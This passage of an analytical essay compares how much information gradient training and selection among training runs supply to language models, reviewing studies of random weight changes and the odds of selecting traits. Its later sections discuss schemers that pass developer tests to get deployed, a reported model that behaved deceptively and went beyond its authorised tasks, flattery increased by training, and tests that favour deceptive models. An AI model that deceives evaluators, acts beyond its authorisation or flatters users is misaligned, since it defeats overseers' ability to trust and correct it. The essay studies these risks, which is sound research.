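Critics of the comparison could object that bits in the weights are not bits about behaviour, and the figure for Pythia supports them. Its 1.2 billion bits amount to about 39 per weight, more than the 32 bits that training software normally uses to store one. The estimate can exceed 32 because it is an upper limit and because training can give weights values that are very rare among random starting weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, the same network could store only about 110 million bits about its data, less than a tenth of the total. Morris and colleagues also note that language models stay useful when developers round each weight to fewer than two bits, which means that much of the precision in the weights has little effect on what a model does.

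This objection weakens the like-for-like figure more than it weakens the others. Capacity and code length both depend on the network's predictions, which are a kind of behaviour, and they still give billions of bits for pretraining.

A stronger objection is that most of what a language model stores is knowledge, while the dispute about evolution is about dispositions, such as whether a model is honest or flatters its users. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates that models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower figure coming from experiments with made-up facts. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. A model could absorb many more bits by learning another million birthdays without any change in its honesty.

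Nobody has measured what share of the bits a model holds concerns dispositions. If it were one in a million, a model holding 29 billion bits would still have 29,000 bits about dispositions, while choosing among a thousand runs supplies at most 10. But gradient descent may supply hardly any bits about an underspecified trait, however large the total, so an average share can't establish which source supplies more for that trait.

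### How much error can the gap absorb?

The table compares the estimates. As a yardstick, choosing among a thousand runs supplies at most 10 bits.

| Measure | Example | Bits from training | How firm is the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a random draw | Pythia, 31 million weights | Up to 1.2 billion | Ignores other networks that do as well |
| Storage in the weights | 8 billion weights | 6 to 29 billion | A capacity, extrapolated from small models |
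| Code length above the final loss | 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 30 billion for each 0.002 bits of extra loss | Overstates slow learning |
| Marks in reinforcement learning | 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems | Up to 320,000 | Perhaps only hundreds |
| Chance of a random draw after pretraining | Best 50 of 5,000 random changes | Up to 400 for similar results | Depends on voting and on the benchmark |

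For pretraining, the conclusion that gradient training supplies far more information than choosing among runs is very robust. The three estimates measure different things and disagree, but each could be a million times too high and still exceed the 10 bits gained by choosing the best of a thousand runs. The weakest estimate is the one based on the chance of drawing such a network at random, because nobody has counted the other networks that would perform as well.

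For reinforcement learning, the gap is large by the usual count, 320,000 bits to 10. If the experiment with 13 numbers is typical, the gap shrinks to about 40 to 1. For fine-tuning a well-pretrained model on tasks it can almost do already, Gan and Isola's results suggest that little gap may remain.

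## When can a few bits of selection decide the outcome?

A choice worth a few bits can matter even though pretraining supplies billions. Every candidate received those billions, so they can't explain why the developer ended up with a network that has some trait instead of one that lacks it.

Hiring works in a similar way. Suppose a hospital interviews eight surgeons from the same medical school. Choosing one adds nothing to what they learned in years of training. But if three in ten of the school's graduates speak Spanish, the choice can decide whether the hospital gets a surgeon who does.

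### What a trait costs

Suppose a fraction *p* of a recipe's runs have some trait. A developer who accepts only networks with the trait keeps that fraction of the outcomes, which takes log2(1/*p*) bits of selection. This number doesn't depend on how many bits training used to build the network. Training affects it only by making the trait common or rare.

With eight runs, the developer can apply up to 3 bits of selection. Suppose her test for the trait is perfect. If 30% of runs have the trait, selecting for it takes 1.7 bits. The chance that all eight runs lack it is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so she gets it 94% of the time. If one run in a million has it, selecting for it takes 19.9 bits, and her chance of getting it is about 8 in a million.

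| Share of runs with the trait | Cost (bits) | Chance of getting it with 8 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99.6% | 5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 94% | 9 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 66% | 23 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.7% | 299 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.0008% | About 3 million |

Having enough bits of selection doesn't guarantee success. If a trait takes exactly 3 bits to select, meaning that one network in eight has it, then eight runs contain one such network on average, but about a third of the time they contain none.

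The bits needed to select for independent traits add up. If she wants three traits that each occur in 30% of runs, she needs 5.2 bits in total, and there is only about a 20% chance that any of eight runs will produce a network with all three. She can therefore use selection to settle one or two open questions about her network's behaviour, but must leave the others to chance.

She will rarely know *p* in advance, and she can't learn much about rare traits from a small number of runs. Even if none of 100 runs has a trait, up to about 3% of the recipe's runs could still have it.

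The reply to the evolutionary argument is therefore right about a network's knowledge and skills, nearly all of which come from training. It fails for traits that training leaves underspecified and that a fair share of runs have, such as the reading shortcuts in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. Two or three bits of selection can decide whether the chosen model has such a trait.

### Choosing and building

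Selection on standing variation in nature has the same limit. In the pesticide example, 5% of the beetles carried a gene for resistance. A field with 10,000 beetles has about 500 resistant ones, so the population survives the spray. A field with eight beetles has a 34% chance of containing a resistant one. Natural populations are usually far larger than a developer's set of runs, so selection in nature can act on much rarer variants. But a larger population only makes it more likely that a useful variant is already present, as the low-armour gene was for the sticklebacks.

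Some behaviours are so unlikely that no feasible number of runs would include them. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) taught language models arbitrary rules, including a cipher that substitutes one letter for another. If the key is a random reordering of the 26-letter alphabet, a network has about a 1 in 4 × 10^26 chance of using the right key by luck. Selecting for it would take 88 bits, but a network can learn the key from examples through gradient descent.

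A developer's choices depend on what earlier training has built. Gröger and colleagues tested this on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. They trained them to answer in 42 writing systems, such as Thai, using either a LoRA adapter or a much simpler add-on that shifts the network's internal state in the same direction for every input. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the model could answer in at least 40 of the writing systems with the adapter, but only 7 or 8 with the simpler add-on. After 105 billion tokens, it could answer in 38 to 41 with the simpler add-on.

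A fixed push can hardly contain instructions for writing Thai, so the later network must already have had the ability and needed only the push to use it. Gröger and colleagues found the push by gradient descent, so this isn't an example of selection. But it does show how pretraining might let a developer choose an ability she would otherwise have to build.

### Neural Thickets

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola measured how common useful variants are around a pretrained network. They made 500 random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counted how many of the changed versions did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

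Gan and Isola call the surroundings of a large model a thicket because many nearby versions of the model are good at particular tasks. Good versions of a small model are rare and hard to find.

The same effect appears in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes helped the network continue a straight line. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the random changes produced many different continuations, and the best few fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so choosing among changes gained nothing. Choosing helped only when training had built several abilities without settling which one the network would use.

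Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, tries 5,000 random changes and combines the outputs of the best 50 networks by vote. It scores each candidate on 200 problems and never uses a gradient. The 50 networks are the top 1% of candidates, which corresponds to about 6.6 bits of selection per network.

RandOpt was tested on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, two versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The seven tasks were four kinds of mathematics problem, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. The comparison methods were PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement learning methods, and evolution strategies (ES), which, like RandOpt, tries random changes but combines all their scores into one small update and repeats the process.

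| Model | Task | Original (%) | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | ES (%) | RandOpt, 50 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | GSM8K | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Countdown | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
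| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 |

RandOpt did worse on some other tasks. On programming with the base version of OLMo 3, it scored 40.5%, compared with 58.5% for GRPO and 61.8% for ES. On chemical reactions with the Instruct version, it scored 43.0%, compared with 51.0% for GRPO.

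The results for small models also don't fit neatly into the contrast between thickets and haystacks. RandOpt did not improve GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and did worse than the other methods on Countdown at 0.5 billion. But at that size it beat them on GSM8K, even though none of the 500 random changes had matched the original model there. One reason may be that the density measurements seem to come from larger random changes than those RandOpt used. Another is that combining the votes of 50 mediocre networks can produce a better answer than any one of them would give.

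Much of RandOpt's success depends on that vote. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, the single best candidate scored 67.9% on GSM8K, and the vote scored 76.4%. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, they scored 48.5% and 59.7%. GRPO, which used no vote, scored 72.1% on GSM8K and 54.1% on MATH-500. Gradient training therefore did better on both tests when each method had to produce one network that answers once.

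A developer can turn the 50 networks back into one, but only with gradient descent. Gan and Isola collected 25,000 of the networks' answers to 500 training problems and fine-tuned the original model on the answers to the difficult problems. The single network scored 74.9% on GSM8K, close to the 76.4% the 50 networks scored by voting. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the search.

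### How much did selection contribute?

Other researchers have reproduced the gains but disagree about where they come from. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on OLMo 3 Instruct. Accuracy rose by 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500, more than Gan and Isola had reported. On GSM8K it rose by only 2.1 points, compared with the 6.6 Gan and Isola had reported.

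Dufour and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and changed the scores that a language model gives every possible token before it writes the next one. They added a random number to each token's score, and each candidate used the same random numbers for every question. One candidate might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" in all its answers, for example. They chose the best candidates and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

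With 1,000 candidates, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 74.7%. In a larger comparison with 5,000 candidates, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three of the other six. The gains therefore don't require a thicket of specialists around the pretrained weights, though such specialists may still exist.

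Dufour and colleagues also tried voting without selection. They sampled answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took the most common one, which scored 77.7% on MATH-500 and 92.1% on Countdown. RandOpt with 5,000 candidates scored 80.7% and 91.7%. Gan and Isola had found voting alone much weaker, at 66.8% on Countdown with the same model. The difference may come from how each group set up the sampling, but if Dufour and colleagues are right, selection added very little for this model.

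Selection helped more when the model was weak. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, voting alone never exceeded 34.3%, while RandOpt reached 37.4%. A weak model's most common answer is often wrong, so removing the worst voters first helps.

Dufour and colleagues also prove that selection can't help if each candidate's randomness changes from one question to the next. A candidate's score on the test problems is useful only if whatever produced it persists when the candidate meets a new problem. Changed weights and fixed token preferences both persist, as does a finished training run.

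*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) covers the case closest to best-of-*N* selection, in which the developer keeps one winner. They ran RandOpt with 1,000 candidates on Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, five times for each task. On new problems, the winners averaged 66.1% on GSM8K, up from 61.5% for the original model, and 14.6% on Countdown, up from 12.2%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 39.8%, even though the winners had scored higher on the problems used to select them. A vote among the top 20 candidates scored 72.4% on GSM8K, 36.0% on Countdown and 53.6% on MATH-500.

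Much better single networks may exist but be too rare to find by chance. Cendra and colleagues tried a search that uses the scores so far to decide which change to test next. One of ten such searches on the 3-billion-weight model found a network that scored 34.5% on Countdown, while the best of 1,000 random changes scored 18.9% on average. Later searches never found the region around that network.

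Gröger and colleagues tried only 300 random changes to each model and kept the best 20. On GSM8K, for 12 of 18 models, at least one of the selected versions still beat the original on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the selected versions did.

They then searched for random changes that would produce each of nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format. For each behaviour, they had already trained a network by gradient descent and measured how far they could alter the solution before it lost half its benefit. Random search succeeded for 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour where this region was widest, and for none where it was narrowest. It also failed in every model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions. This fits the cost formula, since a random change is less likely to land in a smaller region.

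Selecting for two traits at once is harder here too. Gan and Isola found that the random changes that help most with one task tend to hurt on others. In *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by averaging the weights of the best candidate for one task and the best for another. The average beat the original model on both tasks in only 26.9% of 525 trials. Picking one candidate that scored well on both succeeded 49.7% of the time, and choosing and averaging pairs more carefully succeeded 53.1% of the time.

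### From random changes to separate runs

RandOpt's candidates are slightly altered copies of one network, whereas runs with different seeds are trained separately and can end up much further apart. Finding a property in 64% of random changes therefore doesn't mean that 64% of separate runs would have it.

The formula for how many bits of selection a trait requires does carry over to training runs, because it depends only on how common the trait is among the candidates. The effect of selection also still depends on earlier training. A developer who fine-tunes a capable pretrained model with eight seeds may find useful differences among the results because pretraining has already built the underlying abilities. If she trained eight networks from scratch on the same small dataset, she could not expect any of them to have those abilities.

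Two of RandOpt's advantages are harder to transfer. It can try 5,000 candidates because it doesn't train them, although testing each one on 200 problems still means generating a million answers. It also uses 50 winners at once, which multiplies the compute needed for every later answer by 50. A developer who keeps one of eight runs has neither advantage, so the modest results for single winners are a better guide to what she can gain than RandOpt's headline scores.

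### Why not train on the trait instead?

A critic could accept the cost formula and still think selection among runs is unimportant. A developer has to measure a trait to select for it. If she can measure it, she can usually train on it, and gradients will produce the trait more efficiently. Nobody seems to have published this objection in this form, so it is a reconstruction, as are the answers to it here.

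The objection is strong where it applies. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer, so almost any automatic test can serve as a reward. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments, gradient training produced behaviours that random search never did. If one run in a million has a trait, a developer would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding it, while one fine-tuning run on good examples might be enough to teach it. A developer who adds the trait to her training recipe also gets it in future runs, without relying on luck again.

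Developers sometimes have good reason not to train on a measure. The clearest case is a held-out test. A developer with a detector for misaligned aims may worry that training against it would teach the network to fool it. If she uses the detector only to choose among eight finished networks, her choice can pass at most 3 bits of information about the detector to the network she keeps. If 30% of her runs are free of the fault and the detector is perfect, she still has a 94% chance of getting a network without the fault. With a real detector, the result also depends on which faults it misses.

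Other traits take too long to measure during training. Suppose she wants to know whether programs written with the model's help are still easy to maintain a month later. In Gan and Isola's experiments, GRPO made 200 updates, one after another. If each one required a month-long measurement, training would take almost 17 years, whereas she could test eight finished networks side by side in one month. In practice, she might train a second model to predict the long-term result and use its predictions as the reward. The slow measurement would still be useful for choosing among the finished networks, particularly if she doubts the predictions.

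The time needed to judge answers can rule out training in the same way. PPO in those experiments made 600 updates with 128 answers each, or about 77,000 answers. If a medical specialist needed ten minutes to judge each answer, judging them all would take more than six years of full-time work. Judging 100 answers from each of eight networks would take about 133 hours. That sample is large enough to detect a fault that appears in half of one network's answers and none of another's, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

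This last case is weaker than the other two, because the developer could also use the specialist's 800 judgments as training data. Gan and Isola needed only 500 problems to combine their 50 networks into one. Whether a few hundred judgments are better used for choosing or for training probably depends on how common the trait already is. If three of the eight networks have it, the developer may as well keep one of them, but if none do, she has to train for it.

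The reasons that keep a developer from training on a measure often limit selection too. If a test takes a month or occupies a specialist for days, the developer can't run it on thousands of networks. Selection can then decide whether the chosen network has a trait only if a good share of the runs already have it.

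## What does selection favour when the test is imperfect?

The developer with eight runs had a perfect test for the trait she wanted. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and these errors lead to the most serious worry in the evolutionary argument. If some networks behave well on the tests and badly elsewhere, choosing the networks with the best results may select for good behaviour on the tests rather than good behaviour in general.

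A run is *bad* if its network has a fault that the developer would reject if she knew about it, and *sound* otherwise. Selection reduces the share of bad runs if they pass the test less often than sound ones, and increases it if they pass more often.

### Systems that aim to be deployed

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explains why some bad runs might pass especially often. He argues that AI systems will tend to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. He uses "motivation" to predict what a system does, without claiming that anything inside the network resembles a human wish.

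Networks with different motivations could all earn the highest reward in reinforcement learning. A network might pursue reward for its own sake, or follow a patchwork of habits that happen to earn reward on the training tasks. Or it might have an unrelated long-term goal and earn reward because doing so makes it more likely to be deployed. Mallen calls this last kind of network a *schemer*. If the reward is flawed, a network that does what its developers intended will earn less than any of these.

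Most of the model concerns how reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens motivations within one network. The part closest to choosing among runs is what Mallen calls developer iteration. Companies test a trained network before deploying it, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. Held-out tests make it hard for many unwanted motivations to succeed in both training and testing. For example, developers can openly offer a network a high reward for doing something harmful. A network that pursues reward will accept and fail the test, although the same motivation earned it high scores in training.

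A schemer has a reason to pass the test, because it can't pursue its goal in deployment if the developers reject it. Mallen therefore thinks developer iteration ideally selects for the intended motivations, but risks selecting for competent schemers if developers can't reliably identify them. Schemers might still fail because they lack the skill or because developers have good methods for inspecting a network's internals.

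How common a motivation ends up also depends on how common it was before selection. Mallen doesn't expect selection to be strong enough to leave only the motivations that score best. He compares the process to Bayesian updating, in which a starting probability and new evidence together determine the result. When a developer chooses among runs, the starting probability is the share of runs with a given motivation, and the evidence is how often those runs pass. Nobody seems to have measured either number for schemers.

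Oliver Habryka commented that the model leaves out reflection, meaning a system's own reasoning about what it should want, which he expects to strongly influence powerful systems. Mallen agreed in a May 2026 clarification and added that reflection might be the main cause of these systems' motivations. He also expects motivations to change during deployment as systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. If they do, a test result describes a network's motivations only at the time of the test.

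### Pass or fail

Suppose 30% of a recipe's runs are bad, and the test catches 80% of them and never fails a sound run. Out of 1,000 runs, 60 of the 300 bad ones pass, along with all 700 sound ones, so 60 of the 760 runs that pass are bad, or 7.9%.

Now suppose that every bad run passes and a tenth of the sound runs fail. Then 300 bad runs and 630 sound ones pass. The share of bad runs rises from 30% to 32%, so the developer would have done slightly better to pick at random from all the runs.

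In general, if a fraction *p* of runs are bad, *a* is the share of bad runs that pass, and *s* is the share of sound runs that pass, then

chance that a passing run is bad = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

| Bad runs that pass | Sound runs that pass | Share of all runs that pass | Chance that a passing run is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 76% | 7.9% |
| 40% | 100% | 82% | 14.6% |
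| 100% | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 37% | 81% |

The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and developers rarely know the true figure for their tests. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the test catches 60% of faults or 99%. Suppose the 3% of runs that fail are all bad. If the test catches 60% of bad runs, then 5% of all runs are bad, and about 2% of the passing runs are bad. If it catches 99%, only about 0.03% of the passing runs are bad.

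The table also shows how much harm a misleading test can do. A trait's share among passing runs can't exceed its original share divided by the overall pass rate. When 93% of runs pass, that limit is 1.08 times the original share, so a test that favours bad runs can raise their share from 30% to at most 32%. When 37% pass, it can raise their share to 81%. A strict test can therefore be valuable or dangerous, depending on whether it favours sound runs or bad ones.

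A test that catches most bad runs can still make one kind of fault more common among the runs that pass. Suppose 250 of the 300 bad runs have ordinary faults and 50 are schemers. The test catches 240 of the ordinary ones and none of the schemers, which is 80% of all the bad runs. The 760 runs that pass include 10 with ordinary faults and 50 schemers. The share of bad runs has fallen from 30% to 7.9%, but the share of schemers has risen from 5% to 6.6%.

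If schemers are much more dangerous than networks with ordinary faults, the developer may be worse off for having used this test. Here the test raises the schemers' share only slightly, because most runs pass. If only one run in ten passed and schemers always did, their share would rise from 5% of all runs to 50% of those that passed.

### Retraining until a run passes

A developer whose run fails can discard it and train another with the same recipe and a new seed. If she stops at the first pass, needing more attempts doesn't make the network she keeps any more likely to be unusually good at passing.

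With the test that catches 80% of bad runs, each run has a 6% chance of being bad and passing, a 70% chance of being sound and passing, and a 24% chance of failing. She finishes on the fourth run only if the first three fail, which has probability 0.24³. This factor multiplies both the 6% and the 70%, so it cancels, and the chance that her network is bad is again 6 out of 76, or 7.9%.

She applies log2(1/0.76), or about 0.4 bits, of selection however many runs she has to train, because she gives each new run the same test and never compares the runs with each other.

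*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same argument with a list of training ideas instead of a single recipe. In its example, 10% of the ideas produce an aligned system, and 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass the test. If the developer tries ideas at random until one produces a system that passes, that system has a 50% chance of being aligned. According to the post, the figure would probably stay near 10% if she trained against the test, because training would turn misaligned systems that fail into misaligned systems that pass.

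It also concedes that discarding failures helps little if aligned systems are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, about 2% of the systems that pass are aligned.

The cancellation holds for any given recipe, but a developer rarely knows what share of her recipe's runs are bad, and each failure is evidence that the share is high. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 30% or 90% of the runs are bad. With the test that catches 80% of bad runs, a network that passes on the first attempt has a 23% chance of being bad. After three failures, she should think the 90% figure much more likely, and a network that passes on the fourth attempt has a 59% chance of being bad, even though retraining hasn't made the networks any worse.

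Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed a similar pattern in language models' answers to mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get one answer that an automatic checker accepted and one that it rejected. Human experts then examined the accepted answers. They judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Harder problems correspond to worse recipes here. A model gives fewer correct answers to a harder problem, so wrong answers accepted by mistake make up a larger share of all the accepted answers.

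### Taking the highest scorer

A developer who instead picks the top scorer of *N* runs is comparing the runs with each other, and selection becomes stronger as *N* grows. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, proved a rule for this case. If higher-scoring runs are more likely to be misaligned, picking the top scorer raises the chance of misalignment, and that chance never falls as *N* increases. If higher-scoring runs are less likely to be misaligned, both effects reverse. If the score is unrelated to misalignment, picking the top scorer doesn't change the chance of misalignment.

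They proved this for a language model's answers to one prompt. The rule, like the formula for KL divergence, should hold for training runs that use the same recipe, but this extension is an inference from their result.

The table shows how much the relationship matters when 30% of runs are bad. In the second column, the chance that a run is bad rises evenly with its rank, from zero at the bottom to 60% at the top. In the third column, it falls evenly from 60% to zero. In the last column, the bad runs are the lowest 29% and the highest 1%.

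| Runs (*N*) | Risk rises with score | Risk falls with score | Bad runs at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 48% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 5.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 0.6% | 63.4% |

The last column represents a test that is good at detecting poor networks but gives a few bad ones the highest scores. Choosing the best of a handful of runs helps a great deal, because it avoids the low-scoring bad runs. But choosing the best of a hundred makes things much worse, because the hundred will probably include one of the rare bad runs that score highest. A developer who checked her test on ordinary networks would find that higher scores go with fewer faults, and could easily miss the exception among the highest scores.

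The chance of choosing a bad run is highest when the test ranks every bad run above every sound one. For rare traits, this maximum is approximately *Np*.

Africa and Mani also ran experiments that suggest the direction depends on the fault. They trained 108 models to have particular faults and applied seven methods of *consistency training*, which trains a model to be consistent across different answers to a question or different versions of it. Some of these methods pick the highest-scoring of several answers and train on it. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased flattery, measured by whether a model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

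The experiments are only weak evidence about picking the top scorer, because fine-tuning the models on their own answers without selection explained much of the improvement. But selection did contribute to the increase in flattery, which fits the theory if answers that flattered the user also tended to score higher.

### Changing the recipe after a failure

A developer whose network fails will often look for the cause and change the training. OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at completing complex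 tasks. A developer who selected on task completion alone might well have preferred it.

OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the problem while it continues to refine the underlying model. This changes the recipe, so the next version will not be another draw from the same distribution, and the 7.9% in the earlier example no longer applies.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post on misalignment detectors, gives a formula for such cases. In terms of bad runs, it becomes

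odds that a passing run is bad = odds that any run is bad × (*a* / *s*)

A new recipe can change both the share of runs that are bad and the share of bad runs that the test catches. Suppose it reduces the share of bad runs from 30% to 10%. If the test still catches 80% of them, only 2.2% of passing runs are bad. But the new recipe may also make the remaining faults harder to detect. If the test now catches only 20% of bad runs, 8.2% of passing runs are bad, which is slightly worse than before the change. At worst, 30% of runs are still bad and the test catches none of them, so passing gives no evidence that a run is good.

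According to the reply, neither training on a test nor keeping it separate is always better. It recommends using a good test to identify and drop bad training ideas, rather than drawing repeatedly from the same ideas until one passes. This is particularly important when runs are expensive. A company might accept a few failed runs at $10 billion each, but it couldn't keep retraining until a very rare success.

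Mallen warns that a developer who takes this approach and repeatedly sees bad results may end up training on something very similar to her tests. The network may then learn to behave well in tests specifically. He thinks this happened to some extent with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The risk depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so five results give her at most five bits of information about the test to use in the next recipe. If she reads the network's answers and writes new training examples to correct them, she can put far more information about the test into the recipe. The post on misalignment detectors acknowledges that developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, but argues that this causes much less overfitting than training on the test directly.

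### A simulated population of models

The worry that selection favours looking good on the test becomes more serious if each generation of models inherits traits from the last. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this in a simulation without neural networks. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. The *alignment signal* is its effect on the test score, and the *true value* is the good or harm it does in use. A belief is *deceptive* if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

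Each question activates a few beliefs at random, and a model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to have offspring. In the basic version, each child is an exact copy of its parent. The simulation therefore assumes that beliefs are inherited, and doesn't apply to a developer who retrains from random weights with an unchanged recipe. Eicher compares inheritance to fine-tuning an earlier model or reusing its data. He also assumes that beliefs act independently, that their effects add up, and that every evaluator uses the same standard.

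The outcome depended mainly on *ρ*, the correlation between signal and true value. Eicher ran 50 simulations at each setting. When *ρ* was 0, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start was 25%, and the observed share at the end was 34.7%. When *ρ* was 1, no belief could look good and do harm, so none were deceptive. When *ρ* was 0.8, Eicher's formula gives a starting share of about 10%, and the final share varied between simulations.

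The increase at *ρ* = 0 occurred because selection removed beliefs with negative signals, whether they were harmful or not, so a larger share of the remaining harmful beliefs had positive signals and counted as deceptive. It doesn't mean that harmful beliefs became more common overall. In this setting, selection on the test made the models look better but barely changed their average true value, which stayed close to zero at −0.028.

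In one version, Eicher used three groups of beliefs. Benign beliefs typically had high signals and high true values, neutral ones were near zero on both, and the deceptive group had high signals and negative true values. The deceptive group made up 10% of the beliefs at the start, and 31.8% of beliefs were classed as deceptive at the end. But the second figure includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, and many of these probably came from the neutral group. The real increase was therefore probably smaller than the apparent threefold rise.

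The strength of selection made little difference in the basic version, where the deceptive share ended between 19% and 21% at every strength Eicher tried. In a later version, children could replace some inherited beliefs with random new ones. At the strongest selection setting, these mutations raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutations, strengthening selection from the weakest setting to the strongest slightly lowered the models' average true value in use, from −0.058 to −0.083.

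When Eicher improved the test by gradually increasing the correlation between signal and true value, the deceptive share ended 4.4 percentage points lower than without the improvement, but average scores also fell. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own and lowered the average true value. When he combined both changes with mutations, the deceptive share was 8.7 points lower, true value was higher, and scores were about the same.

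Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, but he compared the baseline only with each change alone and with all of them combined, so a better test and mutations might achieve the same result without the changing questions. The simulation also has a single author, who chose the starting distributions himself, so its percentages aren't estimates for real models.

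## Do repeated rounds of selection add up?

A developer who picks one run from ten applies at most 3.3 bits of selection. Natural selection is often weak too, but it acts in every generation, and each generation starts from the survivors of the last. If a laboratory builds each model it releases on the previous one, its small choices might add up in the same way.

Suppose a developer trains ten networks and keeps the best. She then trains ten copies of it further with different seeds, keeps the best of those, and continues for ten rounds. Each choice makes any given outcome at most ten times as likely as picking at random would. Ten choices in a row can therefore make a given sequence of outcomes at most 10^10 times as likely. In general, *k* rounds of best-of-*N* selection supply at most

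*k* × log2 *N* bits

Ten rounds of ten runs supply up to 33.2 bits. One round of a hundred runs costs about as much if every run costs the same, but it supplies only 6.6 bits. Matching 33.2 bits in a single round would take ten billion runs.

Repeated rounds of selection help most when an outcome needs several steps. Suppose an ability needs ten changes in a fixed order, and one run in ten makes the next change. Without selection, the chance that ten runs in a row each make the next change is one in ten billion. If a developer trains ten candidates per round, at least one makes the next change 65% of the time, and when none does, she keeps the network she has. She should need about 15 rounds, or 154 runs. This works only if every change raises the test score by itself, since otherwise she can't tell which candidate to keep.

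Average scores also rise faster with more rounds. *Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization* simulates this with balls that bounce left or right at random. Each stage starts where the previous stage's winning ball landed. The total gain grows linearly with the number of stages but only logarithmically with the number of balls in one stage. The table applies the same idea to a hundred training runs with normally distributed scores.

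| Plan | Cap (bits) | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 100 runs | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 rounds of 10 runs | 33.2 | 15.4 |
| 50 rounds of 2 runs | 50 | 28.2 |

These gains assume that each winner passes on its whole advantage and that its successors vary as much as the first candidates did. In real networks, the successors may vary less, because Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are stable, which could reduce the differences between runs in later rounds. Fifty rounds also take fifty times as long as one round if the runs in each round train in parallel.

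Without inheritance, the rounds don't add up. If the developer discards each winner and starts again from random weights, her tenth network benefits only from the tenth choice, which supplied at most 3.3 bits. If she keeps all ten winners and uses the best, she has chosen one run from a hundred, which supplies 6.6 bits.

### Passing on weights

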